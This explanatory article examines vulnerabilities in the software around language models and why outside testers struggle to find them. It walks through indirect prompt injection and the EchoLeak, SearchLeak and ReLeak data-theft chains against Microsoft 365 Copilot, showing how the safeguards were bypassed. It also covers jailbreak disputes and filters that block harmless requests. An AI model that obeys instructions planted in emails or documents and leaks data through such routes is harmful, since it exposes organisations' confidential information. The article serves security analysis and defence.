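# Vulnerabilities in the software around language models that outside testers cannot see

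## What surrounds a language model, and what an outside tester can see of it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. People almost always use one through other software, which adds instructions, fetches documents, saves notes, runs searches, blocks some requests and records the exchange. The model and everything around it in a product make up the *deployed system*, and the parts other than the model are its *scaffolding*. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) draws a similar boundary but also counts the human operators as part of the system.

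Companies and researchers look for security flaws in these systems largely by *red-teaming*, which means attacking a system as an adversary would. An *internal red team* works for the company that builds or sells the product. An *external researcher* works from outside, invited or not, and often has only a chat window or a paid programming interface. Such a researcher can establish that a product gave out something it should have withheld. It is harder to establish why, because a failure may come from a part other than the model or from the way the parts fit together, as Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026).

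### One request, from prompt to log

Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant what the company agreed with a supplier about delivery dates. Microsoft's published descriptions of how its Copilot products handle a request are a usable guide to what happens next, though other companies arrange the parts of their systems differently.

The request first reaches an orchestrator, the program that decides what happens and in what order. The orchestrator joins the request to a *system prompt*, the instructions that the operator places before the user's text. The user never sees the system prompt, as Connell notes in *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works*. At this point, many assistants also add *memory*, text that the assistant saved in one session and reads again in later ones, such as a preference for short answers or the name of a project.

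The next step is *retrieval*, in which software fetches documents, emails or web pages and adds them to the text the model will read. Microsoft calls this "grounding" and, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, limits it to data the user can already open. In the simpler Copilot Chat, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, retrieval is a web search for a few words that the software generates from the user's sentence. Users can see those words in the citations under the answer for 24 hours, but not if they use the chat pane inside Word or PowerPoint.

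The model then processes the assembled text and outputs an answer or a *tool call*, which is a request for other software to do something, such as search a calendar, send a message or run code. A *connector* is software that links the assistant to an outside service, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for such links. The tool's output goes back to the model as more text, and this loop can run many times before the user sees anything.

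The *moderation layer* surrounds all of this. It consists of filters, account checks and monitors that act on inputs and outputs separately from the model. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for restricted subjects such as parts of biology. In Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a classifier that is triggered passes the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic also sets its classifiers with a "safety margin", deliberately blocking some harmless requests to catch more of the harmful ones. An outside tester whose harmless question is refused may therefore be seeing the effect of this margin rather than a malfunction.

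After the model has answered, Microsoft 365 Copilot does further processing, including more retrieval and checks for security, compliance and privacy, so the text the user sees may differ from what the model wrote. Copilot Chat logs both the prompt and the response for the customer's auditors before the user receives the reply. An administrator can search that log, but a tester with an ordinary account cannot.

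The order of these steps explains *indirect prompt injection*, a kind of attack that hardly existed when chatbots could only hold conversations. The model receives the system prompt, the memories, the supplier's emails and the employee's question as one stretch of text. It has learned in training to obey some of that text and only read the rest, but no fixed barrier enforces the distinction. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user, who need not have typed anything unusual. The harm depends on the scaffolding. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same string of text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an assistant that can write to a database.

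### Four kinds of access

How much of this a tester can examine depends on the access the company grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes three terms for access from software testing and adds a fourth. With *black-box access*, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. *Grey-box access* adds a partial view of the internals. *White-box access* is full access to the model: its weights (the numbers set during training), its activations (the intermediate values it computes while running), and the means to train it further. *Outside-the-box access* is information about how a system was built and deployed, such as code, documents and the results of the company's own tests.

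"Grey-box access" has more than one meaning. Casper and colleagues give examples from inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use the term for access to the deployment surface, which includes logs, system prompts, retrieval stores and records of tool calls but not the model's weights or training data. Their sense is more useful for a product made of many parts, and it covers a filter's score for a particular request. A company's written description of that filter would be outside-the-box information. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) sets out an auditing scheme with black-box tests for the model and grey-box tests for the application around it, on the ground that the application is where an auditor can realistically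 observe and control something.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an imagined incident to show how an investigation depends on access. A financial advice firm runs an assistant on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be a corrupted document in the retrieval store, tampered training data, a prompt injection, a model update or a weak check on the transaction tool. The firm can compare its logs, prompts and stored documents, but it cannot inspect the model itself. The model's maker can look for tampered training data. A regulator with only the inputs and outputs has to infer the cause from the assistant's behaviour, and that conclusion would be harder to defend in court.

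External researchers usually have the same access as a regulator, or less. In the survey of auditors by Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted third parties have grey-box access, government agencies have either white-box or grey-box access, and outside researchers and ordinary users have black-box access. In a newer arrangement, an outside assessor called an *embedded evaluator* works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's.

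Casper and colleagues criticize black-box testing on several grounds. The space of possible inputs is too large to search, so testers have to guess which inputs matter. A developer who knows the tests can patch the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The criticism most relevant to scaffolding is that a black-box tester cannot study the components separately. Engineers normally trace a fault by isolating parts, but someone who only sends prompts may not know what parts there are. Casper and colleagues give the example of an input or output filter, which an outsider cannot test apart from the model it protects. They conclude that auditors should at least state what access they had, and they describe ways to grant more access without leaking the model.

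### Hidden, out of reach, or impossible to tell apart

"Cannot see" covers three different predicaments, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

A part of the system may be hidden from users. At its release, Fable 5 had a safeguard against helping rival AI development that gave users no sign when it acted. Citing the system card, the long safety document Anthropic published with the model, Fortune (2026) reported that the model would "silently downgrade" some such requests. This outside-the-box information exposed a part that the replies did not reveal. According to WinBuzzer (2026), researchers objected that hidden degradation could distort their evaluations, and Anthropic apologised. A changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated two days after the release, records the fix, a safeguard that hands the request to one of the company's Opus models, as the product's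 other safeguards do. WinBuzzer also noted that visible safeguards may be easier to probe.

A tester may know that a component exists but be unable to reach it. Someone with only a chat window cannot place a file in a stranger's document store or change what a connector's server sends back. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list seven kinds of attacker, one of whom can only send prompts and observe outputs. Others control web pages and emails that the system will later fetch, tamper with software components, or have insider access to the logs. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, for instance, involved an email rather than a typed prompt. A tester can set up two accounts and attack one from the other, but showing that a stranger's data would leak requires accessing that data. A *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and within stated rules, removes some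 of the legal danger of such work but does not give testers any access they lack.

In other cases, testers can reach every part of the system but still can't tell from the output which part produced it. Evaluators who ran Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks, found that it switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through some of them. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the switch was recorded in a separate log event, not in the response. With that log event, the evaluators could score the tasks without a switch separately from those Opus had partly done. What testers learn also depends on how they access the model. According to the system card, the apps switch models and notify the user, while the programming interface by default blocks the request and returns a reason. On cybersecurity tasks, the classifiers trigger so reliably that Fable 5 scores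 about as well as Opus 4.8, so outside tests of its hacking skill mostly measure Opus 4.8.

The same confusion can lead to a public dispute. Shortly after the release, a tester known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Anthropic may well be right, but a screenshot doesn't show which model wrote the text in it, and Anthropic holds the records that would. Anthropic still uses switching with newer models. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that a narrow set of higher-risk requests either falls back to a less capable model or is blocked.

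### Two products with the same failure rate

An example with invented numbers shows why attribution matters. Two companies sell assistants that must refuse certain requests. Product A's model answers 40% of forbidden requests, and a filter on its output stops 95% of those answers. Product B's model answers 4%, and its filter stops half of those answers. An outside tester sends 1,000 forbidden requests to each product.

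| Per 1,000 forbidden requests (invented figures) | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 600 | 960 |
| Model answers, filter stops the answer | 380 | 20 |
| Answer reaches the user | 20 | 20 |
| Answers reaching the user with the filter off | 400 | 40 |
| Answers reaching the user if the model never refuses | 50 | 500 |

If both products word their refusals alike, the tester counts 980 refusals and 20 failures for each, a failure rate of 2%, and has no reason to prefer either. If an attacker then finds a way past the filters, product A lets through 40% of forbidden requests and product B 4%. If the attacker instead finds a way to make either model answer anything, while the filters still catch the same proportion of answers, A lets through 5% and B 50%. Which product is safer depends on which part an attacker will beat, and the tester can't learn that from the 2% rate.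 The rate also doesn't show that company A should be working on its model and company B on its filter.

Real systems differ widely in this way. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) put a guardrail (a filter that checks a request before the model receives it) in front of two openly available models and counted the refusals from the guardrail and the model separately. When the guardrail read the attack text as an attacker would send it, it accounted for 41 to 45% of the refusals. When the request arrived through a channel that the guardrail did not read, its share was zero. Its share rose to 99% when the experimenters gave it the plain request that a disguised one concealed, which no filter in a working product would receive. All three settings would have the same description in an ordinary results table. In one comparison, one guarded system refused all 100 harmful requests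 and another refused 91. The guardrail produced 99 of the first system's refusals and none of the second's.

Zhang and colleagues note that these figures show each part's share of the refusals, not how much harm it prevented. A system whose guardrail does nothing may still be safe if the model refuses well. Splitting the refusals took no extra testing, because the experimenters ran the guardrail themselves and knew the exact sentence it returned when it blocked something, which an outsider does not know. Other researchers have managed to separate guardrail refusals from model refusals while testing a working product from outside, but Zhang and colleagues call this a research problem in its own right. Zhang and colleagues also ran this part of the study on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to rule out a vendor's moderation layer as an explanation for the results.

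Counting the filter's blocks and the model's refusals separately also helps with the opposite fault, refusing harmless requests. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) put a filter called Jev in front of a model and ran tests that included safe questions that sound dangerous. The filter blocked 24 of these questions and the model refused another three. An outside tester would see 27 refusals and the model would look overcautious, although the filter caused nearly all of them.

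### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose next that a tester sends 3,000 forbidden requests to a product and the product blocks all of them (again an invented case). If the true failure rate is *p*, each test is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* tests are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the value of *p* at which that probability drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p* the left side is close to −*np*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

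Clean test results are real evidence, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) defends them against critics who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Kaur calculates that 2,995 tests without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Showing that it is below 1% takes only 299 clean tests, but showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes almost 300,000. Even a rate of 0.1% would allow up to 1,000 failures in every million forbidden requests.

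The calculation also assumes that the tests are roughly independent, and test prompts rarely are, because people write them in families from a few templates. With 25 variants to a family and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, Kaur's correction, a first approximation, reduces the effective number of tests to 29% of the total. The 3,000 tests then count as about 880, and the ceiling rises to about 0.34%. When a skilled attacker sends a hundred probes and adjusts each to the last reply, the whole sequence counts as one trial.

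Scaffolding adds a further limit, because the ceiling applies only to the kind of input the tester sent. Kaur shows that a clean result on one distribution of inputs sets no limit on failures under another, unless something links the two. If all 3,000 requests came through the chat box, the tester has learned nothing about how the system handles instructions hidden in an email.

The ceiling also does not carry over to another configuration of the same model. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported in February 2026, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking switched on, the attack got through by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models resist far better. Opus 5 as a browser agent let through no attack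 in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's account of its system card. By the rule of three, that result gives a ceiling of about 2.3%, if the scenarios count as independent draws. A bare "0%" does not support even that ceiling. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a "0%" reported without a count or a rounding rule does not identify an exact zero.

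Configurations also change quickly. Fable 5 had a safeguard on 9 June 2026 that was replaced two days later, and by August its flagged biology requests went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. A tester who finished 3,000 clean runs in the first week had a sound result, but only for a configuration that was no longer in use.

### The case for testing from outside

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box testing is "minimally necessary", the least that any audit should have. They reason that the same training data, training method or architecture can yield many different models, so inspecting these cannot tell an auditor how the finished model behaves. Querying the model gives direct evidence. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect every component as well. A black-box audit also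 exposes few trade secrets, can cover situations that have not yet arisen, and needs no redesign when the company changes its architecture. It is inexpensive to repeat, unlike a test of a hiring committee.

The argument is stronger for scaffolding. Customers of product A use the model and the filter together, so the rate they experience is 2%. A white-box study of A's model alone would report 40%, but nobody can buy the model without the filter. In a real example, Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, but different safeguards. Someone who examined only the weights would find no difference between them.

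Cen and Alur's argument is weakest where it claims, almost in passing, that black-box results "are guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That holds for a fixed system whose output depends only on what the auditor types. With memory, retrieval and connectors, the output also depends on text that the auditor did not write and often cannot supply. A crash test is informative only because the tested car is like the cars on sale. Cen and Alur themselves list ensuring that audit evidence reflects the deployed system as unfinished work. They also grant that black-box audits cannot uncover a developer's intentions or show how to correct a fault, and they would often add grey-box access, so they are closer to Casper and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest. Both groups want audits to begin with queries, but they disagree about how often queries are enough.

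Cen and Alur also ask who should bear the burden of proof, which affects how much outsiders get to see. If an auditor must presume that a system complies until the evidence shows otherwise, the company has no reason to volunteer its logs or filter records, because any gap in the evidence works in its favour. If the company must instead prove that the system complies, it needs that evidence to make its case.

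## Retrieval: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, the research department of the security start-up Aim Security, found that a stranger could steal a company's confidential data by emailing one of its employees. The attack used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's messages and files. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft.

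Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April but found further problems in May, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on the public record, dates the full fix to May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June, Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and Aim Labs released its own account. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told Goldman that five months was unusually long for a fix. Gruss said it took that long partly because the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about this kind of flaw.

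Aim Security gave the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10, and Microsoft said nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. No evidence contradicts Microsoft's statement, but outsiders cannot check it because the relevant records belong to Microsoft and its customers. Copilot's audit records have also had gaps.

### Why a stranger could influence the answer

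Only an organisation's employees can put questions to its Copilot, but the attacker in Aim Labs' scenario needed no account or prompt because Copilot could retrieve the attacker's email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history for anything relevant to the question. Colleagues wrote most of that material, but anyone who knows the employee's address can send email to the mailbox. When the employee asks about a subject that an outsider's email seems to cover, the software may fetch the email and place it beside the internal documents.

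Copilot's rule of retrieving only what the user can open does not stop this attack, because the employee can open both the stranger's email and the confidential files, and the rule ignores who wrote a document. Ravia calls the result an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. The equivalent in ordinary computing is a program with few permissions that gets a more privileged program to open files for it.

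The label "zero-click" can mislead. Goldman's article describes Copilot as reading mail in the background, but in Ravia's account the email does nothing until the employee asks a question that leads Copilot to retrieve it. Someone who never used Copilot would not have triggered the leak.

The novelty of the attack is also debatable. Reddy and Gujral write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, called EchoLeak an extended variant of data thefts already seen in a dozen products. Ravia's own claim is narrower and easier to defend, namely that earlier demonstrations either needed the user to point a chatbot at a malicious page or could extract only very limited data. Willison also gives the simplest diagnosis, that a system is vulnerable to data theft whenever it combines access to private data, exposure to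 text that an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. An assistant that searches both a mailbox and internal files has the first two from the start.

### The safeguards that failed together

Microsoft already ran a classifier to detect indirect prompt injection, which it calls cross-prompt injection, and stop hidden instructions before they reached the model. The classifier let Aim Labs' email through. Ravia explains that the email looked like an ordinary request to its recipient, and that there are few good collections of real injections to train a classifier on. Business mail is full of instructions, so a much stricter classifier would presumably block many legitimate messages.

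Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers, because a web address can contain data and whoever runs the site can read the address of every request. The filter missed some ways of writing links and images. The gap for images was worse because a browser requests them automatically, without a click from the user.

The link remover was backed up by a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a web page may load material. The policy should have stopped the browser from contacting an attacker's server even after the link remover failed, and it did block direct requests. But the list included many of Microsoft's own services, and one of them would fetch outside content for a visitor. The data could therefore reach the attacker's server through that service without violating the policy.

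Aim Labs found that they could keep the email off the list of sources that Copilot normally shows under an answer, where an attentive employee might otherwise have noticed it as unfamiliar. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen something like a broken image. Ravia concludes that, as far as Aim Labs knew, neither an administrator's settings nor an employee's caution could have prevented the attack. Microsoft was therefore the only party able to stop it, and probably the only one with much chance of noticing it.

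The case also shows why a stack of safeguards can be weaker than it looks. Aim Labs worked through the safeguards one at a time. Two of the three, the link remover and the list of sites, followed fixed rules, so an attack that used a gap in either one would get past it every time. Suppose that each safeguard stops 90% of random attacks (an invented figure) and that they fail independently. One random attack in 1,000 then gets through all three. But if the attacker knows both gaps, only the classifier can stop an attack, and one in ten gets through.

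### What ordinary tests would have missed

Ravia names GPT-4 as the model behind Copilot at the time. Someone who tested GPT-4 alone would have had no mailbox, link remover or web page to examine. They could have found that the model follows instructions in a document, but users often want this, for example when they paste in a list of requests from a colleague. The instructions in EchoLeak were dangerous because they came from outside the organisation, and a test of the model alone does not involve an organisation.

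A tester with a Copilot account who only typed prompts would have come closer to finding the flaw but still missed it. If the tester asks for confidential files, Copilot shows files the tester is allowed to read, which is not a breach. If the tester asks for a link to an outside site, the link remover will probably work as designed. The theft happens when the browser makes a request after the model has finished writing, so it does not appear in a transcript of the conversation. Testing the classifier separately would not have been conclusive either, because some filters classify a request differently when documents are added to it.

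### What Aim Labs could see from outside

Aim Labs found the chain without access to Copilot's code or Microsoft's records, which is some evidence against the idea that outsiders cannot see failures in scaffolding.

Aim Labs managed this by working outside the chat box as well as in it. Ravia's account implies that the researchers controlled both ends of the attack, with an outside address to send from, a Copilot account to receive the email, and a server that recorded whatever reached it. They could therefore tell which safeguard had failed at each stage. If Copilot acted on the email, the classifier had let it pass. Links that survived removal were visible in the answer. A website sends its content security policy to every visitor's browser, so the researchers could read Microsoft's list, which Ravia reproduces in full. The server's log showed whether any data had arrived.

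The team saw less of Copilot's retrieval than of any other part. Microsoft does not publish the details of the retrieval engine, so the team did not know which embedding model it used. (An embedding model turns text into lists of numbers so that software can search by meaning.) They assumed a common design and tested an idea on one of OpenAI's embedding models, but could not apply the result to Copilot. They then tried a cruder approach and confirmed that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. Ravia does not say how often this happened, so nobody outside Microsoft can estimate how often a real employee's questions would have triggered the leak.

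Microsoft alone could also know how close its classifier had come to blocking the email, and whether anyone had sent a similar one before January. Outsiders could not fully check the repair either. They can confirm that a known attack has stopped working, but a flaw may have other routes that they never tried. Microsoft itself discovered in May that further problems remained after the April fix.

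A tester limited to prompts and replies would have missed EchoLeak. Aim Labs, which could also send email, watch the browser and run its own server, found it after about three months of reverse engineering. Access to the link remover's rules might have shortened that work considerably. But access alone was evidently not enough, because Microsoft had full access and still learned of the chain from Aim Labs. Email is also unusually easy for outsiders to reach, and Aim Labs would have had no way into an assistant that retrieved only from a private archive.

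### Defences, and what they cost in usefulness

Some of Microsoft's changes address the specific route the attack used. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from outside material, and that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict the use of external messages. Gruss wanted a more fundamental change, telling Goldman that the basic design flaw was "the fact that agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same 'thought process'."

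One proposal is to separate trusted from untrusted text. In the mild version, the software marks everything from outside the organisation and instructs the model to treat it only as information. Copilot loses little usefulness, since it can still use the supplier's email to answer a question about delivery dates. But this defence relies on the model to follow the instruction, and the attacker is trying to mislead the model. Reddy and Gujral also want a strict version, in which outside text never appears in the same prompt as internal documents. This would be a real barrier, but it would also make Copilot bad at answering the supplier question, which may require comparing the supplier's emails with the company's own contract.

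Another option is to control access by provenance, meaning where a piece of text came from. Reddy and Gujral suggest sorting sources into tiers by how far the company trusts them and drawing each answer from a single tier. Copilot would use internal sources by default and look at outside ones only when the user asks. Employees would then have to know in advance that the answer is in an email from outside the company. If they didn't, Copilot would leave out that information without telling them. Provenance is also hard to track, because once a colleague has saved a supplier's attachment to a shared folder, outside text is in an internal source.

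Under the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security, a program should have only the access its task requires. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. But Copilot would then overlook a new customer's first message about such a project. Another way to apply least privilege is for the software to ask the user before it contacts an outside site. That preserves more of what the product can do, but it interrupts people, and those who see many such requests tend to approve them by habit.

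It is uncertain how much protection each measure would give. Reddy and Gujral present a grid of defences against the steps of the attack, in which separating text and restricting sources limit what the instructions can do but do not stop data from leaving, while tighter lists of permitted sites and human approval do stop it. Their commentary describes the grid's ticks as results "in our tests", but the paper elsewhere states that they ran no experiments, so the grid rests on reasoning alone. They also give no figures for lost usefulness, and they leave open which combination of measures would give firm guarantees without badly degrading the product. Blocking the routes by which data can leave seems the least disruptive option, since few employees need Copilot to load pictures from strangers' websites, but it is difficult because Copilot kept gaining new routes.

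### ReLeak: three more routes in 2026

On 3 December 2026 the same research team, by then part of the security company Cato Networks, published three more attack chains against Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. All three begin with an unread email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary question, but they differ in how the data gets out. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes one route through images, one through documents that Copilot creates, and one through the sandbox in which Copilot runs code. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) points out that the sandbox could send traffic out, although Microsoft's documentation had described it as blocked from doing so.

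Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another Copilot flaw, in which the instructions came from a link the victim had to click, rather than from a retrieved email. The link led to Microsoft's own site. Copilot's output filter failed because it cleaned the answer only after Copilot had finished writing it, but the browser was already displaying the text and loading images as Copilot wrote.

| Flaw | How the instructions arrived | How data left | Fixed |
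|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Retrieved email | Image request, relayed by a Microsoft service | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Link the user clicked | Image request, relayed by Bing | By mid-June 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Retrieved email | Code run in Copilot's sandbox | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | Retrieved email | Link inside a document Copilot created | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | Retrieved email | Image request, relayed by Bing | 15 November 2026 |

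The same kind of safeguard failed again. Microsoft's injection protections blocked none of the three ReLeak chains, according to Faisal, and the image route repeated EchoLeak's pattern of passing data out through a Microsoft service. SearchLeak had also used Bing this way, and Microsoft had patched it before Cato sent in its first ReLeak report on 29 July. The patch evidently closed one path through Bing and left another open. The other two routes got around a different kind of control, the list of permitted sites that governs what the employee's browser may load. The data left from Microsoft's own systems, when background software processed a file or the sandbox ran a program. Tightening the browser's list, one of the stronger defences in Reddy and Gujral's grid, would not have stopped either route.

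Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection against such attacks, and its verdict leaves out Microsoft's faster response. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so Microsoft took four to sixteen weeks to deal with each, compared with about five months for EchoLeak. Cato knows of no customers affected. Other assessments do agree with Cato about the underlying design. For example, Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Agent Security Risks*, a rating by another security vendor, still describes Copilot as taking in outside emails and documents without isolating them by source.

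The weakness also exists outside Microsoft. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a zero-click leak of work tickets and internal documents from Rovo, an assistant made by the software company Atlassian, despite controls that customers could set on its web searches. Criminals have also adopted the idea. In October 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Barracuda had found real phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

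## Tool calls: connectors that change after they are tested

The damage from an attack like EchoLeak depends on what the assistant can do after reading the planted text, and much of that ability comes from connectors. The businesses that run connectors can change them at any time, so an assistant that a company tests in May could have different abilities in June, even if the model is the same.

### How an assistant learns what it can do

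*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) describes how tool calls usually work. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it accepts. The orchestrator gives the model this information along with the user's request. To call a tool, the model outputs the tool's name and a value for each input, and the orchestrator runs the matching software. Because the model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, rewriting a description can change the model's behaviour much as a new system prompt would.

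The orchestrator checks that a tool call has the right form, but not whether the call is wise or who influenced it. For example, the model may have copied an input from a stranger's email. In one demonstration by Ananto and colleagues, which used dummy tools that did nothing, the orchestrator ran a tool and the model then refused the request in its reply. A tester who read only the reply would have thought the safeguard had worked. That safeguard was a sentence in the system prompt, and nothing checked the call before it ran. The researchers reported the missing check to the maintainers of LangGraph, the orchestration software involved.

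A connector also has permissions, which users typically grant through OAuth, a standard that lets one program use an account on another without learning the password. The permissions are divided into named scopes, such as reading files or deleting them. Scopes limit what the connector may do with the account, and its tools determine which of those actions the model can trigger. A connector that already has a broad scope can add a tool for deleting files without requesting new permission.

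### Who controls each end

The assistant's maker controls the orchestrator and decides which connectors appear in its directory. The customer's administrator decides which of those connectors employees may use. The connector's operator writes the tool descriptions and runs the server. According to *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, Anthropic warns customers that connected services process data on their own infrastructure and under their own terms. A customer who has told Claude to process data in a particular region has no assurance that the connector will process it there too.

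A connector's operator may pass the request on to another AI service. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviewed all 487 connectors in Claude's directory and found that 189 appear to use a second AI service. Antipov gives the example of a search for a Zoom meeting, which Zoom may send to outside models. A red team that has tested Claude thoroughly has not tested those models and may not know which ones they are.

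Even a complete list of tools can leave out most of what a connector does. PromptArmor's entry for Jentic, a connector that works with Claude, lists three tools, which search for services, load details about them and execute requests. These tools give access to more than 10,000 programming interfaces. Jentic could add or remove hundreds of them without changing the list that the model reads.

### Six weeks of changes

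PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 of them, or 37%, had changed in at least one way. Antipov's headline about the study states that a third of connectors for Claude and ChatGPT changed their permissions within six weeks, but a new permission was only one of many changes that the study counted.

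| What changed | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools on existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed the inputs they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding instructions to the model's context | 283 |
| New permission scopes | 86 |
| Connectors that changed their network addresses | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained a tool able to write | 21 |
| Tools reclassified from read-only to able to write | 12 |
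| Connectors that gained a new place to display output | 8 |

Changes to permissions in the strict sense were rare. Among PromptArmor's examples, the Slack connector went from one scope to 34, Brex added 16 and Dropbox went from none to eight. If the total of 86 new scopes includes these, the three connectors account for 57 of them, and at most 32 connectors, or about 1.3% of the sample, gained any. The 21 read-only connectors that gained write access make up 0.8%. These are the most worrying changes, and both percentages are far below 37%.

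Counting only scopes would miss much of what changed. Dropbox's connector went from eight tools to 24, and the number that could write data rose from three to ten. By the end, four of its tools could delete or overwrite data, up from none. Someone who approved the connector in May had approved one that could do much less. PromptArmor adds that such changes rarely come with a notice or a new request for consent, but it doesn't count how often they do.

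PromptArmor describes the 2,517 connectors in its sample as already live, but the two directories together held 1,442 in early May and 2,468 at the end of June. So the sample seems to include many connectors that were added partway through and had less time to change. The share that changes in a full six weeks could well be higher than 37%. The title's figure of one change every nine minutes is an average across all the connectors. Most did not change at all, but Datadog's had 310 recorded changes. The average implies about 6,700 changes, while the kinds of change in the table add up to about 3,900.

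PromptArmor sells connector monitoring, so it benefits if customers find these numbers alarming. The study counts changes, not harms, and most new tools are presumably just new features. Outsiders can check the underlying facts fairly easily, though, because a connector has to declare its tools to any assistant that uses it.

### How a clean result expires

In a hypothetical case, a company tests an assistant whose only connector reads tickets from a project tracker. The testers plant instructions in 3,000 tickets, and the model follows them 5% of the time, but it has no way to send anything out. No data leaks, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the leak rate. A week later, the tracker's operator adds a tool to the connector that sends email. The model still follows planted instructions 5% of the time, but the leak rate could now be as high as 5%, fifty times the earlier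 bound.

The new tool supplied a way to send data out, the last of Willison's three conditions for data theft. Such a case is plausible, since PromptArmor mentions formerly read-only connectors that gained tools for sending email.

Changes in wording can have a similar effect even when no tool is added. During the study, ChatGPT gained a field that lets a connector place instructions directly in the model's context. The number of connectors using it rose from zero to 283 in under two months. Most use it to help the model work with their tools, but the text can also affect what the model does elsewhere. One connector, Aleph, instructs the model to submit feedback whenever a tool gives a wrong or incomplete result, and PromptArmor points out that this feedback could contain the user's sensitive data. A tester who examined each connector separately would miss any effect that one connector's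 instructions had on the use of another.

An assistant with several connectors is more likely to change in a given period than any one of them. If each connector has a 37% chance of changing in six weeks and they change independently, the chance that five all stay the same is 0.63⁵, or about 10%. At a steady rate, half of all assistants with five connectors would have changed within 13 days. The more serious change, from read-only to able to write, is much less likely. At the 0.8% rate, an assistant with five connectors has about a 4% chance of at least one such change in six weeks.

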